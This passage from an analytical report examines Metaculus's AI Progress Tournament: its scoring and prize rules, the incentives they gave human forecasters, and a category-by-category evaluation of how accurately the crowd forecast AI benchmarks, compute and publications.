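The larger changes would have come from dropping the bets and the weights that grew with the number of forecasters. Without those weights, a two-year question with 30 forecasters would have counted about as much as a six-month question with 100. Late entrants would also have lost less under peer scores, because a score of zero now means matching the average forecaster rather than matching an evenly spread forecast.

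Metaculus now also gives less weight to some questions that are closely related to others in the same tournament. This would have suited the AI Progress Tournament, which asked about 30 indicators at several dates. Without it, a forecaster who happened to submit wider distributions before the GPU price spike, for instance, would have been rewarded twice for the same luck.

### Scoring a single moment

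Metaculus uses a different method for its 2026 contest with the blog Astral Codex Ten. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, entrants had until 17 January 2026 to submit their forecasts. Metaculus then took a snapshot of the forecasts, which determines the ranking and how the $10,000 in prize money is divided. Forecasters can keep updating their forecasts, but later changes affect only the site's general leaderboards.

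Metaculus calls a score taken at one moment a spot score. It also uses spot scores to compare AI systems with professional human forecasters, because a program can update its forecasts every hour and a person can't, so an average over time would partly measure persistence. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the professionals were well ahead in each of four quarterly tournaments.

Metaculus now lists a spot scoring time of 15 December 2020 for the tournament's SuperGLUE question, one day after the question opened. Scoring the contest at that moment would have tested whether people expected systems to pass the human score, which they did about three weeks later. It would also have removed most of the head start on paper counts and given every entrant the same, clearly defined forecast horizon. People with little time could have competed on equal terms, but one day is too short to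 research 29 questions, so a snapshot after two or three weeks would have been fairer.

If only an early snapshot had counted for prizes, the main drawback would probably have been less accurate closing forecasts for the funder, because fewer people would have returned to revise their answers. Prieto evaluated the combined forecast at closing, after two months of updates.

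## Dividing the prize money and deciding who qualifies

In each round, Metaculus added up each forecaster's points and paid fixed amounts to the top five. The Bayes Prize went to the top five across all three rounds, and the Dreyfus Prize went to the winners of the essay contest. Metaculus set out the amounts in its rules for entrants.

| Rank | Maximum Likelihood Prize | Hill Climbing Prize | Deep Learning Prize | Bayes Prize | Dreyfus Prize |
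|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $2,200 | $3,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $2,250 |
| 2nd | $1,500 | $2,000 | $1,750 | $5,000 | $1,750 |
| 3rd | $1,300 | $1,750 | $1,300 | $3,500 | $1,250 |
| 4th | $1,100 | $1,250 | $1,050 | $2,500 | $750 |
| 5th | $900 | $1,000 | $900 | $1,500 | $500 |
| Total | $7,000 | $9,000 | $7,500 | $20,000 | $6,500 |

Someone who came first in every round and overall would have won $15,200, about 35% of the $43,500 for forecasting. The forecasting prizes could also have gone to 20 different people. The Deep Learning Round's two-year questions were probably the most useful scored questions to a funder, but that round paid $1,500 less than the Hill Climbing Round. Metaculus does not explain the difference.

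### Why a prize for rank can reward dishonest forecasts

The log score is proper, so entrants should report their honest beliefs to get as many points as possible. But winning a prize requires finishing in the top five, which is a different goal from maximizing points.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, illustrate the conflict with one event, two forecasters and one prize. The cautious forecaster thinks the event is 80% likely, and the rival thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the cautious forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. By reporting 95% instead, the cautious forecaster would win whenever the event happens, raising that chance to 80%. On a quadratic score that runs from 0 to 1, this exaggeration lowers the cautious forecaster's expected score by only (0.95 − 0.80)², or 0.0225.

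The same logic applies to someone who is behind in a long contest:

chance of overtaking = Φ((μ − d) / σ)

Here d is the number of points by which the entrant trails, μ is how many points they expect to gain on the rival over the remaining questions, and σ is the standard deviation of that gain. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its center. An entrant who is 100 points behind and expects to match the rival from now on, with a σ of 50, has about a 2% chance of overtaking. If more extreme forecasts would lower μ by 20 points but double σ to 100, their chance would be about 12%. The leader has the opposite incentive and can protect the lead by staying close to the crowd's forecasts.

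The tournament's schedule weakened this incentive because no questions resolved until two months after forecasting closed, so entrants couldn't see the standings while forecasting. But someone with a modest record on the site could still guess that an ordinary performance would not beat Metaculus' best forecasters, and that they would need a few lucky gambles to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen estimated the effect by simulating tournaments under Metaculus' scoring rule. In a five-question contest with 30 other entrants, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and reported them finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting two of the five forecasts raised this to 17.3%. In a simulation with 100 entrants and 30 questions, which is closer to one round of the AI tournament, the forecaster who knew the true probabilities reached the top five about 10% of the time. Some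 slightly inaccurate forecasters did so about 15% of the time because their scores varied more. The simulated entrants could not update their forecasts or copy one another, so the exact figures don't apply to Metaculus.

Asking more questions helps because skill accumulates faster than luck. If a stronger forecaster gains an average of δ points per question on a weaker one, and the gain has a standard deviation of σ, then over n independent questions:

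chance that the weaker forecaster finishes ahead = Φ(−√n × δ / σ)

If δ is a fifth of σ, the weaker forecaster has a 33% chance of outscoring the stronger one over five questions, 16% over 25 and 4% over 75. The Bayes Prize, which was the largest, was therefore harder to win by luck than the round prizes. But many of the questions concerned the same indicators, so luck mattered more than the number of questions suggests. With the equivalent of 42 independent questions, the chance is about 10%.

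*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best forecaster can gain by reporting more moderate beliefs than they hold, however many events there are. It also shows that two contestants will be roughly truthful if they are uncertain enough about the events and about which of them is better. Entrants in the AI tournament, who forecast without seeing any results, may have nearly met that condition.

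Some real competitors optimize for rank. Witkowski and colleagues cite the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. The winner modeled what rivals would submit and searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. There is no comparable evidence about the AI tournament's entrants.

### What a few points were worth

Metaculus states that an older contest leaderboard determined the winners. The top of the stored version of the overall leaderboard shows how much prize money depended on small differences. The final payouts may have differed, partly because the leaderboard does not show who met all the entry rules.

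| Overall rank | Points | Scored questions answered | Bayes Prize for that rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2,372 | 75 | $7,500 |
| 2nd | 2,337 | 75 | $5,000 |
| 3rd | 2,262 | 75 | $3,500 |
| 4th | 2,185 | 75 | $2,500 |
| 5th | 2,044 | 74 | $1,500 |
| 6th | 1,870 | 75 | nothing |

First and second place were 35 points apart, a 1.5% difference that was worth $2,500. That gap was close to the leader's average score per question, about 32 points. Scores on a single question could vary much more. On the Metaculus leaderboard for the Deep Learning Round, entrants who answered only one question have scores from −268 to 216.

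One unusual result or corrected answer could therefore have reversed the order at the top. Metaculus seems to have changed three of its recorded answers to the composite index questions. Metaculus (2025) now has a general policy that such corrections do not change prizes it has already announced.

The two later rounds suggest that both skill and luck mattered. Two of the top five in the Hill Climbing Round were also in the top five of the Deep Learning Round. If luck alone had ranked the 25 or so people who took both rounds seriously, about one person would be expected to make both top fives. The sample is small, and it gives little reason to think that the first-place finisher was better than the second.

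### Remedies and their costs

Organizers have practical reasons for paying by rank. Witkowski and colleagues note that one large prize attracts more attention and is cheaper to administer than many small payments. But they prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly the best strategy in every case.

The proof is simple for one yes-or-no event. Once the rivals' forecasts are fixed, any report leads to one of four results: the forecaster always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. Since there are infinitely many probabilities to report, many reports must lead to the same result, so an honest report can't always be better than every alternative.

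Their solution is a weighted lottery. For one event, forecaster i wins with probability:

fᵢ = (1/n) × (1 + Rᵢ − average R of the other forecasters)

Here n is the number of forecasters and R is a proper score between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the cautious forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning by honestly reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%, so exaggerating no longer improves their chances.

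But the lottery is close to random. With n entrants, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 20 would have at most a 10% chance. The method also needs a score with fixed limits, which a pure log score lacks, though Metaculus now caps its scores in practice. Metaculus says its baseline scores on numerical questions range from −230 to 183, a span of 413 points. A forecaster who beat the average rival by 33 points, as the community prediction did on SuperGLUE, would have a 5.4% chance of winning in a field of 20, compared with 5% for an average entrant, and few people would do two months of research for that small an advantage.

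Witkowski and colleagues also propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, this almost certainly picks the best forecaster, and it can also rank forecasters to award several prizes. However, with 24 questions and 20 entrants, the average entrant would win 1.2 lotteries, so luck would still largely decide the ranking. The method also assumes that forecasters see the questions as unrelated, which they plainly would not in a tournament that asked about GPU prices at several dates.

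Metaculus chose to pay everyone in proportion to a function of their score. Metaculus introduced its first version in April 2021, as forecasting on AI progress ended:

share of the prize pool ∝ coverage × e^(total score)

Coverage is the proportion of the questions' lifetimes during which the entrant had an active forecast. The change removed the sudden drop in prize money from fifth place to sixth, but it also rewarded copying the community prediction. In one tournament, on trading policy, a program that did this would have come first and won about 15% of the money. Ten people running copies of it would have taken most of the pool. Metaculus responded by hiding the community prediction at the start of each question.

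The exponential also turned modest leads in score into very large leads in prize money. Sylvain reports in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* that in some tournaments one person won more than 90% of the pool, which discouraged people who fell behind early. Since March 2024, Metaculus has generally paid in proportion to the square of each entrant's total peer score, with nothing for negative totals. In the past tournaments compared in Sylvain's companion post, *New Tournament Scoring*, the new rule would have cut the best forecaster's average share from 41% to 21% and raised the top ten's combined share from 61% to 73%. The Bayes Prize paid its whole pool to the top five, with 37.5% going to first place.

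As a rough comparison, squaring the stored points would have given second place 97% as much as first, and sixth place 62% as much. Peer score totals would probably be further apart, because peer scores measure only the difference from other forecasters.

The squared rule still rewards some gambling. If S is a forecaster's total score, then:

average of S² = (average of S)² + variance of S

A forecaster who expects a total of 600, with a standard deviation of 100, could increase the average of S² by about 3% by raising the standard deviation to 150. But the gamble would not be worthwhile if it also lowered the expected total by 11 points. For a forecaster who expects a total of zero, the same increase in spread would more than double the expected payment, because negative totals carry no penalty. So strong forecasters have little incentive to distort their forecasts, but weak ones have a considerable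 incentive. Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

Reputation can create the same incentive as money, since a forecaster can advertise a first-place finish and keep quiet about a poor result. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, but the organizers might then have to offer larger prizes. Metaculus publishes its leaderboards, so anonymity would also remove one of the reasons people take part.

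### The entry rules

To win a round prize, entrants had to make at least one forecast on every question in the round, including the out-of-sample questions. For the Bayes Prize, they had to answer every question in the tournament. The organizers stress in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress Discussion* that this means "even the hard ones".

This rule also prevents people from improving their rank by picking easy questions, which can be a serious problem on sites that average accuracy. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the problem exists for the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster averaging 0.09 should expect to worsen that average by forecasting any event with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know the exact probability. The AI tournament added up points instead of averaging them, so skipping a question usually meant giving up points. The stronger reason for the rule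 was that Metaculus wanted to compare accuracy across horizons.

For the Hill Climbing and Deep Learning prizes, entrants also had to leave at least three comments on the round's questions. Sempere and Lawsen write that the organizers added this rule because the first round drew very few forecasts. They may have meant few comments, since requiring comments would hardly increase the number of forecasts. They also report that one of the site's top ten forecasters described commenting less over time to avoid helping rivals, especially in tournaments with prize money.

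The rule required three comments across about 30 questions, a rate of 10%, which is about how often a typical top forecaster already commented. Sempere and Lawsen found that the site's top ten forecasters commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9%.

Each person could use only one account. Without this rule, someone could have entered opposite gambles from two accounts and greatly increased the chance that one of them would finish in the top five. Part of the old points also came from bets against other forecasters, so a cheat could have won points from extra accounts set up to forecast badly. Metaculus required winners to verify their identity, which would stop one person from openly collecting two prizes but would not expose a losing account created to help a winning one.

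Metaculus would have needed Hypermind's user records to enforce its ban on entering the parallel contest. Entrants probably gave up little by complying, because Hypermind's prizes were much smaller.

### How many people answered everything

The stored leaderboards show how many entrants met the first condition for a prize. They count only scored questions, so fewer entrants may have also answered the out-of-sample questions and left three comments.

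| Round | Entrants | Answered every scored question | Share | Of these, finished below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill Climbing | 94 | 20 | 21% | 6 |
| Deep Learning | 76 | 25 | 33% | 4 |

The first round's leaderboard can't be used in the same way, because Metaculus credits some entrants with as many as 45 questions but lists 29 for the round.

On the Metaculus leaderboard for the Hill Climbing Round, 40 of the 94 entrants answered just one question, and 24 answered more than one but fewer than 23. Those who answered one were probably regular Metaculus users who noticed an interesting question, and a stricter or looser rule would hardly have affected them. The rule mattered more for people who knew a lot about a few subjects. One entrant earned 400 points on five questions, an average of 80, while the round's leader averaged 30. This may have been partly luck, but someone with a real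 advantage on five questions could not win a prize without answering the rest.

Missing a single question could cost a forecaster a prize. Ten people in the Hill Climbing Round answered 23 of the 24 scored questions, including the person in third place, a rank worth $1,750. If Metaculus applied the rule strictly, that person won nothing and everyone below moved up. The person in fifth place overall, who answered 74 of 75 questions, would likewise have lost $1,500 to the person in sixth. Nobody in the Deep Learning Round missed exactly one question, so the ten may all have overlooked the same one, perhaps because it was easy to miss on the site. Automatic reminders could have prevented many of these omissions.

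Because few entrants qualified, each qualifier had a larger expected prize. In the Hill Climbing Round, $9,000 divided among 20 qualifiers averaged $450 each, and one in four would win a prize. In the Deep Learning Round, the average was $300. These odds also reduced the need for extreme forecasts, although entrants could not know in advance how few rivals would qualify.

In return, Metaculus got forecasting records it could compare. When one person answers only questions about images and another answers only questions about share prices, it is hard to tell from their totals who forecasts better. The 20 people who answered all 24 questions in the Hill Climbing Round faced the same tasks over the same two months.

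The evidence about careless answers is mixed. Six of the 20 qualifiers in the Hill Climbing Round finished with negative totals, one with −2,666. Under the old points system, forecasters generally lost points only when they were both wrong and confident, so these people would have done better by copying the crowd. They may have rushed through questions that didn't interest them, but overconfidence or deliberate gambling would produce the same pattern. One qualifier went from −392 points in the Hill Climbing Round to 491 in the Deep Learning Round and finished ninth. Open Philanthropy's evaluation lists weaker engagement as one possible reason why the tournament's combined forecasts were less accurate than usual for Metaculus.

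Metaculus could have scored a missing answer as if the entrant had agreed with the crowd, an option Sempere and Lawsen discuss. Specialists could then have answered only the questions they knew about without gaining an unfair advantage. Peer scores now do something similar, because an unanswered question earns zero, the same as an average forecast. But because prizes depend on the square of the total score, someone who answers half of a tournament's questions wins about a quarter as much as someone who answers all of them with the same average score.

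Participation may matter more than any of these details. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which makes the software for Good Judgment Open, commented on an earlier forum post by Sempere and Alex Lawsen that getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem than which questions they chose. If so, the compulsory rule hurt a tournament that wanted a large dataset. The rule probably suited the regulars well enough, but a separate bonus for answering everything would have rewarded them without excluding everyone else.

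### The essay prize

The $6,500 Dreyfus Prize paid for explanations of forecasts. Metaculus noted that forecasters sometimes gave these in comments, but that the scoring system did not directly reward them for it.

Metaculus accepted entries from February to April 2022, about a year after forecasting closed, and writers did not need to have taken part in the tournament. Metaculus asked for 700 to 2,000 words, with a limit of 3,000, and required each essay to include at least three forecasts from its site. The judges gave two thirds of the weight to quality and one third to relevance:

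total mark = (2/3) × quality + (1/3) × relevance

Quality covered originality, clear writing, a sound understanding of forecasting and AI, and how well the writer combined the tournament's predictions into a coherent view. Relevance meant addressing the medium- and long-term future of AI, especially the questions of when AI might transform society and what effects that would have.

Metaculus reports that one winning essay, by the user marius.hobbhahn, compared the community's answers to different questions about how suddenly transformative AI would arrive. The community predicted a gradual change when asked about the economy or science in general, but a rapid one when asked about transformative AI directly. A decision-maker would have to choose between these forecasts, but a list of them can miss the conflict because each might look reasonable alone.

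Sempere and Lawsen point out in their forum post that an essay's reasoning can read well without being correct, and the judges could not check claims about the coming decades. The organizers also seem to have relaxed Metaculus's limit of one entry per participant, since two of the five winning essays were by the same author. That author would have received between $1,250 and $4,000, depending on where the two essays placed.

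## Judging the forecasts and what they told the funder

By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had a clear answer. Prieto scored the Metaculus prediction for each of them as it stood when the question closed. The evaluation came with a spreadsheet of every forecast, result and score, so anyone can check the averages and see which questions they depend on.

### How accurate the forecasts were

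The average log score was 0.701, so the typical forecast gave the true answer about twice the probability density of an even spread over the allowed range (e^0.701 ≈ 2.0). The median score was 0.868, and the middle half of the scores ran from −0.165 to 1.502. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance".

The scores vary so much that the average is itself uncertain. Their standard deviation is about 2.2, so:

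standard error of the average ≈ 2.2 / √n

If all 69 questions were independent, a 95% interval for the average would run from about 0.2 to 1.2. But the questions covered only 30 indicators. If they were equivalent to 42 independent questions, the interval would run from just above zero to 1.4, and the data would barely rule out the possibility that the crowd did no better than an even spread.

About 70% of the forecasts (48 of 69) beat the even spread. That is better than it sounds, because even a perfect forecaster would lose to the even spread quite often. A Metaculus employee illustrated this with the total of two dice. Someone who knows the exact odds gives a total of 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 or 12 less probability than an even spread over the eleven possible totals would. Those totals come up a third of the time, so that person beats the even spread only two times in three.

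The tournament did much worse than the rest of the site. The average for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or nearly nine times the density of an even spread. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder, or that forecasters put less effort into them despite the prizes. Timing probably explains part of the gap as well, because outcomes are much easier to forecast shortly before they are known. Forecasting on 45 of the 69 questions closed many months before their target dates, which is unusual for Metaculus.

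Prieto also compared the tournament with the series that Metaculus had run on its AI subdomain in 2019–20. Forecasters in that series averaged 1.766 on continuous questions without the tournament's prizes, but that average covers only 11 questions. If their scores varied as much as the tournament's did, the gap between the two averages is about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

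The subdomain's 23 yes-or-no questions averaged 0.246 and gave a weak hint of too little confidence. Prieto fitted this equation:

log odds of the event = β × log odds of the forecast

A well-calibrated crowd would have a β of 1. The estimate was about 2, which would mean events the crowd called 70% likely happened about 85% of the time. But the estimate is uncertain enough that the crowd may have been well calibrated.

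The tournament's weak scores fit a broader pattern in earlier analyses of AI questions. One from July 2021 covered 64 resolved AI questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias toward faster progress. Another, from March 2023, found that Metaculus scored worse on a set of AI questions than on its questions in general. Metaculus replied with an analysis of all 152 AI questions it had resolved, which found that its forecasts were significantly better than chance but worse than the site's average.

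### How far the average rests on a few questions

Grouping the spreadsheet's scores by category changes the picture considerably.

| Category | Questions | Average log score | Median log score | Beat an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 19 |
| Publications | 17 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 14 |
| Economy | 10 | 1.21 | 1.70 | 8 |
| Compute | 10 | −0.60 | 0.87 | 7 |
| All | 69 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 48 |

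Compute has the worst average by far, but its median is the same as the tournament's. The two GPU price questions account for its low average. Without them, the compute average rises to 0.97 and the overall average to about 0.93.

The benchmark average is instead pulled up by four questions that scored between 5.3 and 6.8. Without them, the other 28 average 0.04, about level with chance. Two of the four are the Montezuma's Revenge questions, whose scores came from a spike at the edge of the range. The other two asked about WikiSQL and WikiText-103 in June 2021, and the crowd scored well on them because its forecasts were very narrow and almost exactly right.

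Dropping only the best or only the worst results would skew the average. Without all six outliers, the overall average is 0.60, a little below the published figure. The median hardly depends on them, so it better summarizes performance on an ordinary question. By median, forecasters did best on economic statistics, most of which change slowly, and worst on benchmarks, the category most informative about AI.

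### Whether forecasters expected too much or too little

To test for bias, Prieto looked at where each result fell in the forecast distribution. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability that the forecast for question i gave to a result of x or lower, and xᵢ is the actual result, then:

uᵢ = Fᵢ(xᵢ)

A u of 0.9 means the result was higher than 90% of the forecast distribution. If the forecasts are well calibrated, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Values cluster near 1 when forecasters underestimated the results and near 0 when they overestimated them. For perplexity, where lower is better, Prieto reversed the scale so that a high u always meant faster progress than expected.

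Prieto found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between the share of results at or below each value of u and the share expected from a calibrated forecaster. That gap is about 0.13 in the spreadsheet, and with 69 questions it would have to exceed about 0.16 to count as evidence against calibration.

But errors in opposite directions can cancel. Splitting the questions by category gives the following, with u as a percentile.

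| Category | Results in the bottom quarter of the forecast | Results in the top quarter | Average percentile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 7 of 32 | 15 of 32 | 63 | 52–74 |
| Publications | 9 of 17 | none | 23 | 13–32 |
| Compute | 4 of 10 | none | 24 | 8–40 |
| Economy | 3 of 10 | none | 37 | 21–54 |

The spreadsheet's percentile column differs slightly from its quartile labels, and would put 16 benchmark results in the top quarter and 10 publication results in the bottom quarter. Either way, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and publications. They also tended to overestimate the economic indicators, but not by enough to rule out chance. Prieto found that benchmarks differed significantly from the other categories, except perhaps the economy.

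These intervals treat every question as independent. A more cautious method averages the percentiles for each indicator and counts each indicator once. Nine of the 13 benchmarks average above the 50th percentile, and chance would produce nine or more 13% of the time. All six publication indicators average below it, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The evidence is therefore stronger that forecasters expected too many papers than that they expected too little progress on benchmarks, although one slowdown in publishing could have affected all six fields.

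Eight of the nine publication results in the bottom quarter concern computer vision, language and reinforcement learning. These are the largest fields, and the crowd seems to have expected their exponential growth to continue. Forecasts for newer topics, such as few-shot learning, were much closer.

The size of the bias also changed with the horizon:

| | Maximum Likelihood Round (6 months) | Hill Climbing Round (12 months) | Deep Learning Round (24 months) |
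|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentile, benchmarks | 77 | 65 | 47 |
| Benchmark results in the top quarter | 7 of 11 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 11 |
| Average percentile, publications | 34 | 20 | 13 |

At six months, forecasters clearly underestimated progress on the benchmarks. At two years their errors were balanced, partly because several of the later questions concerned benchmarks whose records had stopped improving. Even without the Montezuma's Revenge and WikiSQL questions, where an unchanged record put the result at the bottom of the forecast, the two-year results fell on average at only the 58th percentile of the forecasts.

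The spreadsheet's notes include a possible cause for the short-range misses. On PASCAL-Context, a set of photographs in which systems label every pixel, the middle half of the forecast for June 2021 ran from 58.94 to 59.01, but the record reached 60.50. Prieto thought forecasters had anchored on the existing record as weeks passed without news, although the trend over several years made a jump of this size unsurprising.

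Something similar happened with the January 2022 question on the One Billion Word benchmark. A few days before forecasting closed, researchers set a new record. The Metaculus prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good track records, then narrowed around that result, while the simpler community prediction stayed wider. Researchers lowered the perplexity further, to 20.25, compared with the Metaculus median of 21.46. The best forecasters may have been the most confident that the record would not be beaten.

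Overconfidence was a wider problem. The middle 80% of a calibrated forecast should miss about 14 results out of 69, and these forecasts missed 22. Three of those were unchanged records at the edge of the range, but 19 is still too many. Prieto writes that when forecasts were too optimistic, they were badly so, with results more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. The spreadsheet supports a milder version of this claim, with 14 results below the 10th percentile and 24 between the 10th and the 50th. That means 37% of the overestimates fell below the 10th percentile, when one would expect 20%.

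### The GPU price miss

The question on GPU price-performance, measured in graphics points per dollar, produced the tournament's two worst scores. For June 2021, the Metaculus prediction had a median of 62.9, with the middle half of the distribution between 60.9 and 65.9. The actual figure was 40.8, so each graphics point cost about 54% more than the median forecast implied.

Almost no forecasters expected this result. Metaculus lists a baseline score of −158.9 and a peer score of 10.4 for the community prediction on this question. These scores mean that, on average over the two months of forecasting, the community prediction gave the true answer about 1/24 of the probability density that an even spread would have, but 23% more than a typical individual forecaster did.

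The Metaculus prediction at closing scored even worse, at −8.07, which means it gave the actual outcome about 1/3,200 of the probability density that an even spread would have. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since one averages a simple crowd forecast over time and the other is for a weighted forecast at closing. But the weighted forecast was also narrower than the crowd's, which lowered its score because both were centered on the wrong number.

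Forecasters on the January 2022 question had until mid-March 2021, a month longer, and they raised their median to 68.8. The result was 23.2, which Metaculus recorded only as "below lower bound" because the allowed range started at 40. The community had given a 2% probability to a result below 40.

The causes of the price jump were temporary and the indicator later recovered, so the miss is weak evidence about the long-run trend in chips. The two questions should still count when judging the crowd, because forecasters should leave some probability for price shocks. In June, the community put a 0.3% chance on any value below 35 points per dollar.

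The finding that compute forecasts were biased doesn't depend entirely on GPUs. The eight results that don't involve GPUs average the 30th percentile, with a 95% interval of 13 to 48. But six of the eight concern TOP500 supercomputers, and three of those measure the same total, so the evidence that forecasters were too optimistic about the computing power available for AI is weak.

### Whether longer forecasts were worse

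Prieto tested the effect of horizon by fitting a straight line:

log score = a + b × days between closing and resolution

The 95% interval for b ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per day, with or without an adjustment for question category, so Prieto reported no strong evidence that longer horizons hurt accuracy. But the interval is wide. The horizons of the June 2021 and February 2023 questions differ by about 550 days, and over that span the interval is consistent with a change in score of up to 1.1 in either direction. A fall of 1.1 would take an average score of 0.7 well below chance.

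Some recorded horizons are also too long because they run to the day Metaculus settled the question. Metaculus did not settle its Cityscapes question about June 2021 until 22 November of that year (Metaculus, 2020). Seven other first-round questions have horizons of 157 to 281 days for the same reason, or because the data came out late.

Sorting the questions by round avoids the problem:

| Round | Questions | Average log score | Median log score | Median size of miss |
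|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | 24 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1% |
| Hill Climbing | 22 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 5% |
| Deep Learning | 23 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 9% |

The log scores still show no steady decline. Of the 14 indicators that appear in all three rounds, seven have a better log score in the last round than in the first, and the other seven have a worse one. Prieto's finding therefore holds with better data on the dates, though 14 pairs are too few to reveal a modest effect.

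The last column, the gap between the median forecast and the result as a percentage of the result, shows a different pattern. The typical miss grew with every round, and for the 14 repeated indicators it rose from about 2% to 4% and then 5%. Forecasters were further off at longer range, as one would expect, but they also drew wider curves, so the results were no more surprising to them than before. Metaculus also widened some of the allowed ranges, and an even spread over a wider range is easier to beat. For GPU price-performance, the range covered 60 points for June 2021 and 80 for January 2022.

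Both results are useful to a funder. The two-year forecasts were less precise than the six-month ones, but forecasters expected this, and their stated uncertainty was about as reliable at two years as at six months. These results don't cover the six- and ten-year questions, none of which had come due when Prieto wrote.

Prieto also found no link between the score and the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100. Other research suggests that most of the gain from a larger crowd comes before it reaches 30 people. The effects of crowd size and horizon are hard to separate in this tournament, because the last round had both longer horizons and fewer forecasters (a median of 31 per question, compared with 65 in the first round). But the last round did not score far worse than the first, as it should have if small crowds and long horizons had both seriously hurt accuracy.

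### What Open Philanthropy learned and did next

Prieto wrote that the results were consistent with AI advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined benchmarks while public attention and practical effects lagged behind, but gave reasons to doubt this interpretation. Some of the non-benchmark indicators had an unclear connection to AI. Most of the questions also concerned dates before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a period that felt very different to Prieto from mid-2023.

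The breakdown by round is another reason to doubt that forecasters misjudged the pace of AI in general. If they had, the underestimates should have grown with the horizon, because a wrong growth rate causes larger errors over two years than over four months, but the underestimates shrank. The six-month misses look more like overconfidence that a record would stand for a few more weeks, which is a mistake about how records arrive.

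A Metaculus employee asked Prieto how much weight to put on the benchmark result. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress up to then, but did not assume this would continue, since forecasters had probably already learned to expect more. In response, Metaculus staff opened a question on whether the community would keep underestimating progress on benchmarks.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have said publicly how the results affected its views or its grants. It later recommended a $532,400 grant to Metaculus for a series of tournaments comparing how well large language models and people forecast. The grant came through a request for proposals on testing language-model agents on consequential real-world tasks, so its stated purpose was to measure what AI systems can do. The grant notice doesn't mention the 2020–21 tournament.

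The sum was more than five times the original $100,000 contract. Metaculus has since run a regular series that matches the description. In the fifth tournament, from January to April 2026, 173 programs forecast on 297 scored questions, all about events due by May. A short horizon lets organizers score hundreds of questions within months, which the AI Progress Tournament could not do.

Open Philanthropy also supported the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get better forecasts from experts and skilled amateurs. By 2025, Open Philanthropy's website listed forecasting as a focus area separate from its work on the risks of advanced AI. These steps and the question list it commissioned from Arb Research show a continuing interest in forecasting, but there is no credit to the tournament's results in the published notices.

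### How the findings compare with later scorings

Other research since 2023 has supported Prieto's benchmark finding. The closest comparison is a set of forecasting contests on AI benchmarks that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, which included forecasts from Hypermind, the company that had hosted the parallel run. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests) underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a test of competition mathematics. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated, and Hypermind's forecasts were the furthest below the actual results. Poor forecasters alone therefore can't explain Metaculus's weak showing in its own tournament.

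The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a larger test, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions in 2022 about threats to humanity. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests how well AI systems understand long texts, and the last row is about AI systems winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025.

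| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These surprises are larger than the tournament's benchmark misses, and they come from forecasts made two or three years ahead, a range at which the tournament's errors had balanced out. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. The institute asked about tests on which language models still had a long way to go, whereas many of the tournament's two-year questions were about records that had little room left for improvement or that researchers had stopped trying to beat.

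The institute also compared people with two simple rules, one predicting no change and one continuing the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of the group's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's forecast and perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat continuing the trend. The tournament's results suggest that neither rule works for every question. Predicting no change would have failed on COCO and PASCAL-Context, and forecasters seem to have overestimated the number of papers by continuing the trend.

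Like the tournament's entrants, forecasters in that study did not make the same error about everything. They were also too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

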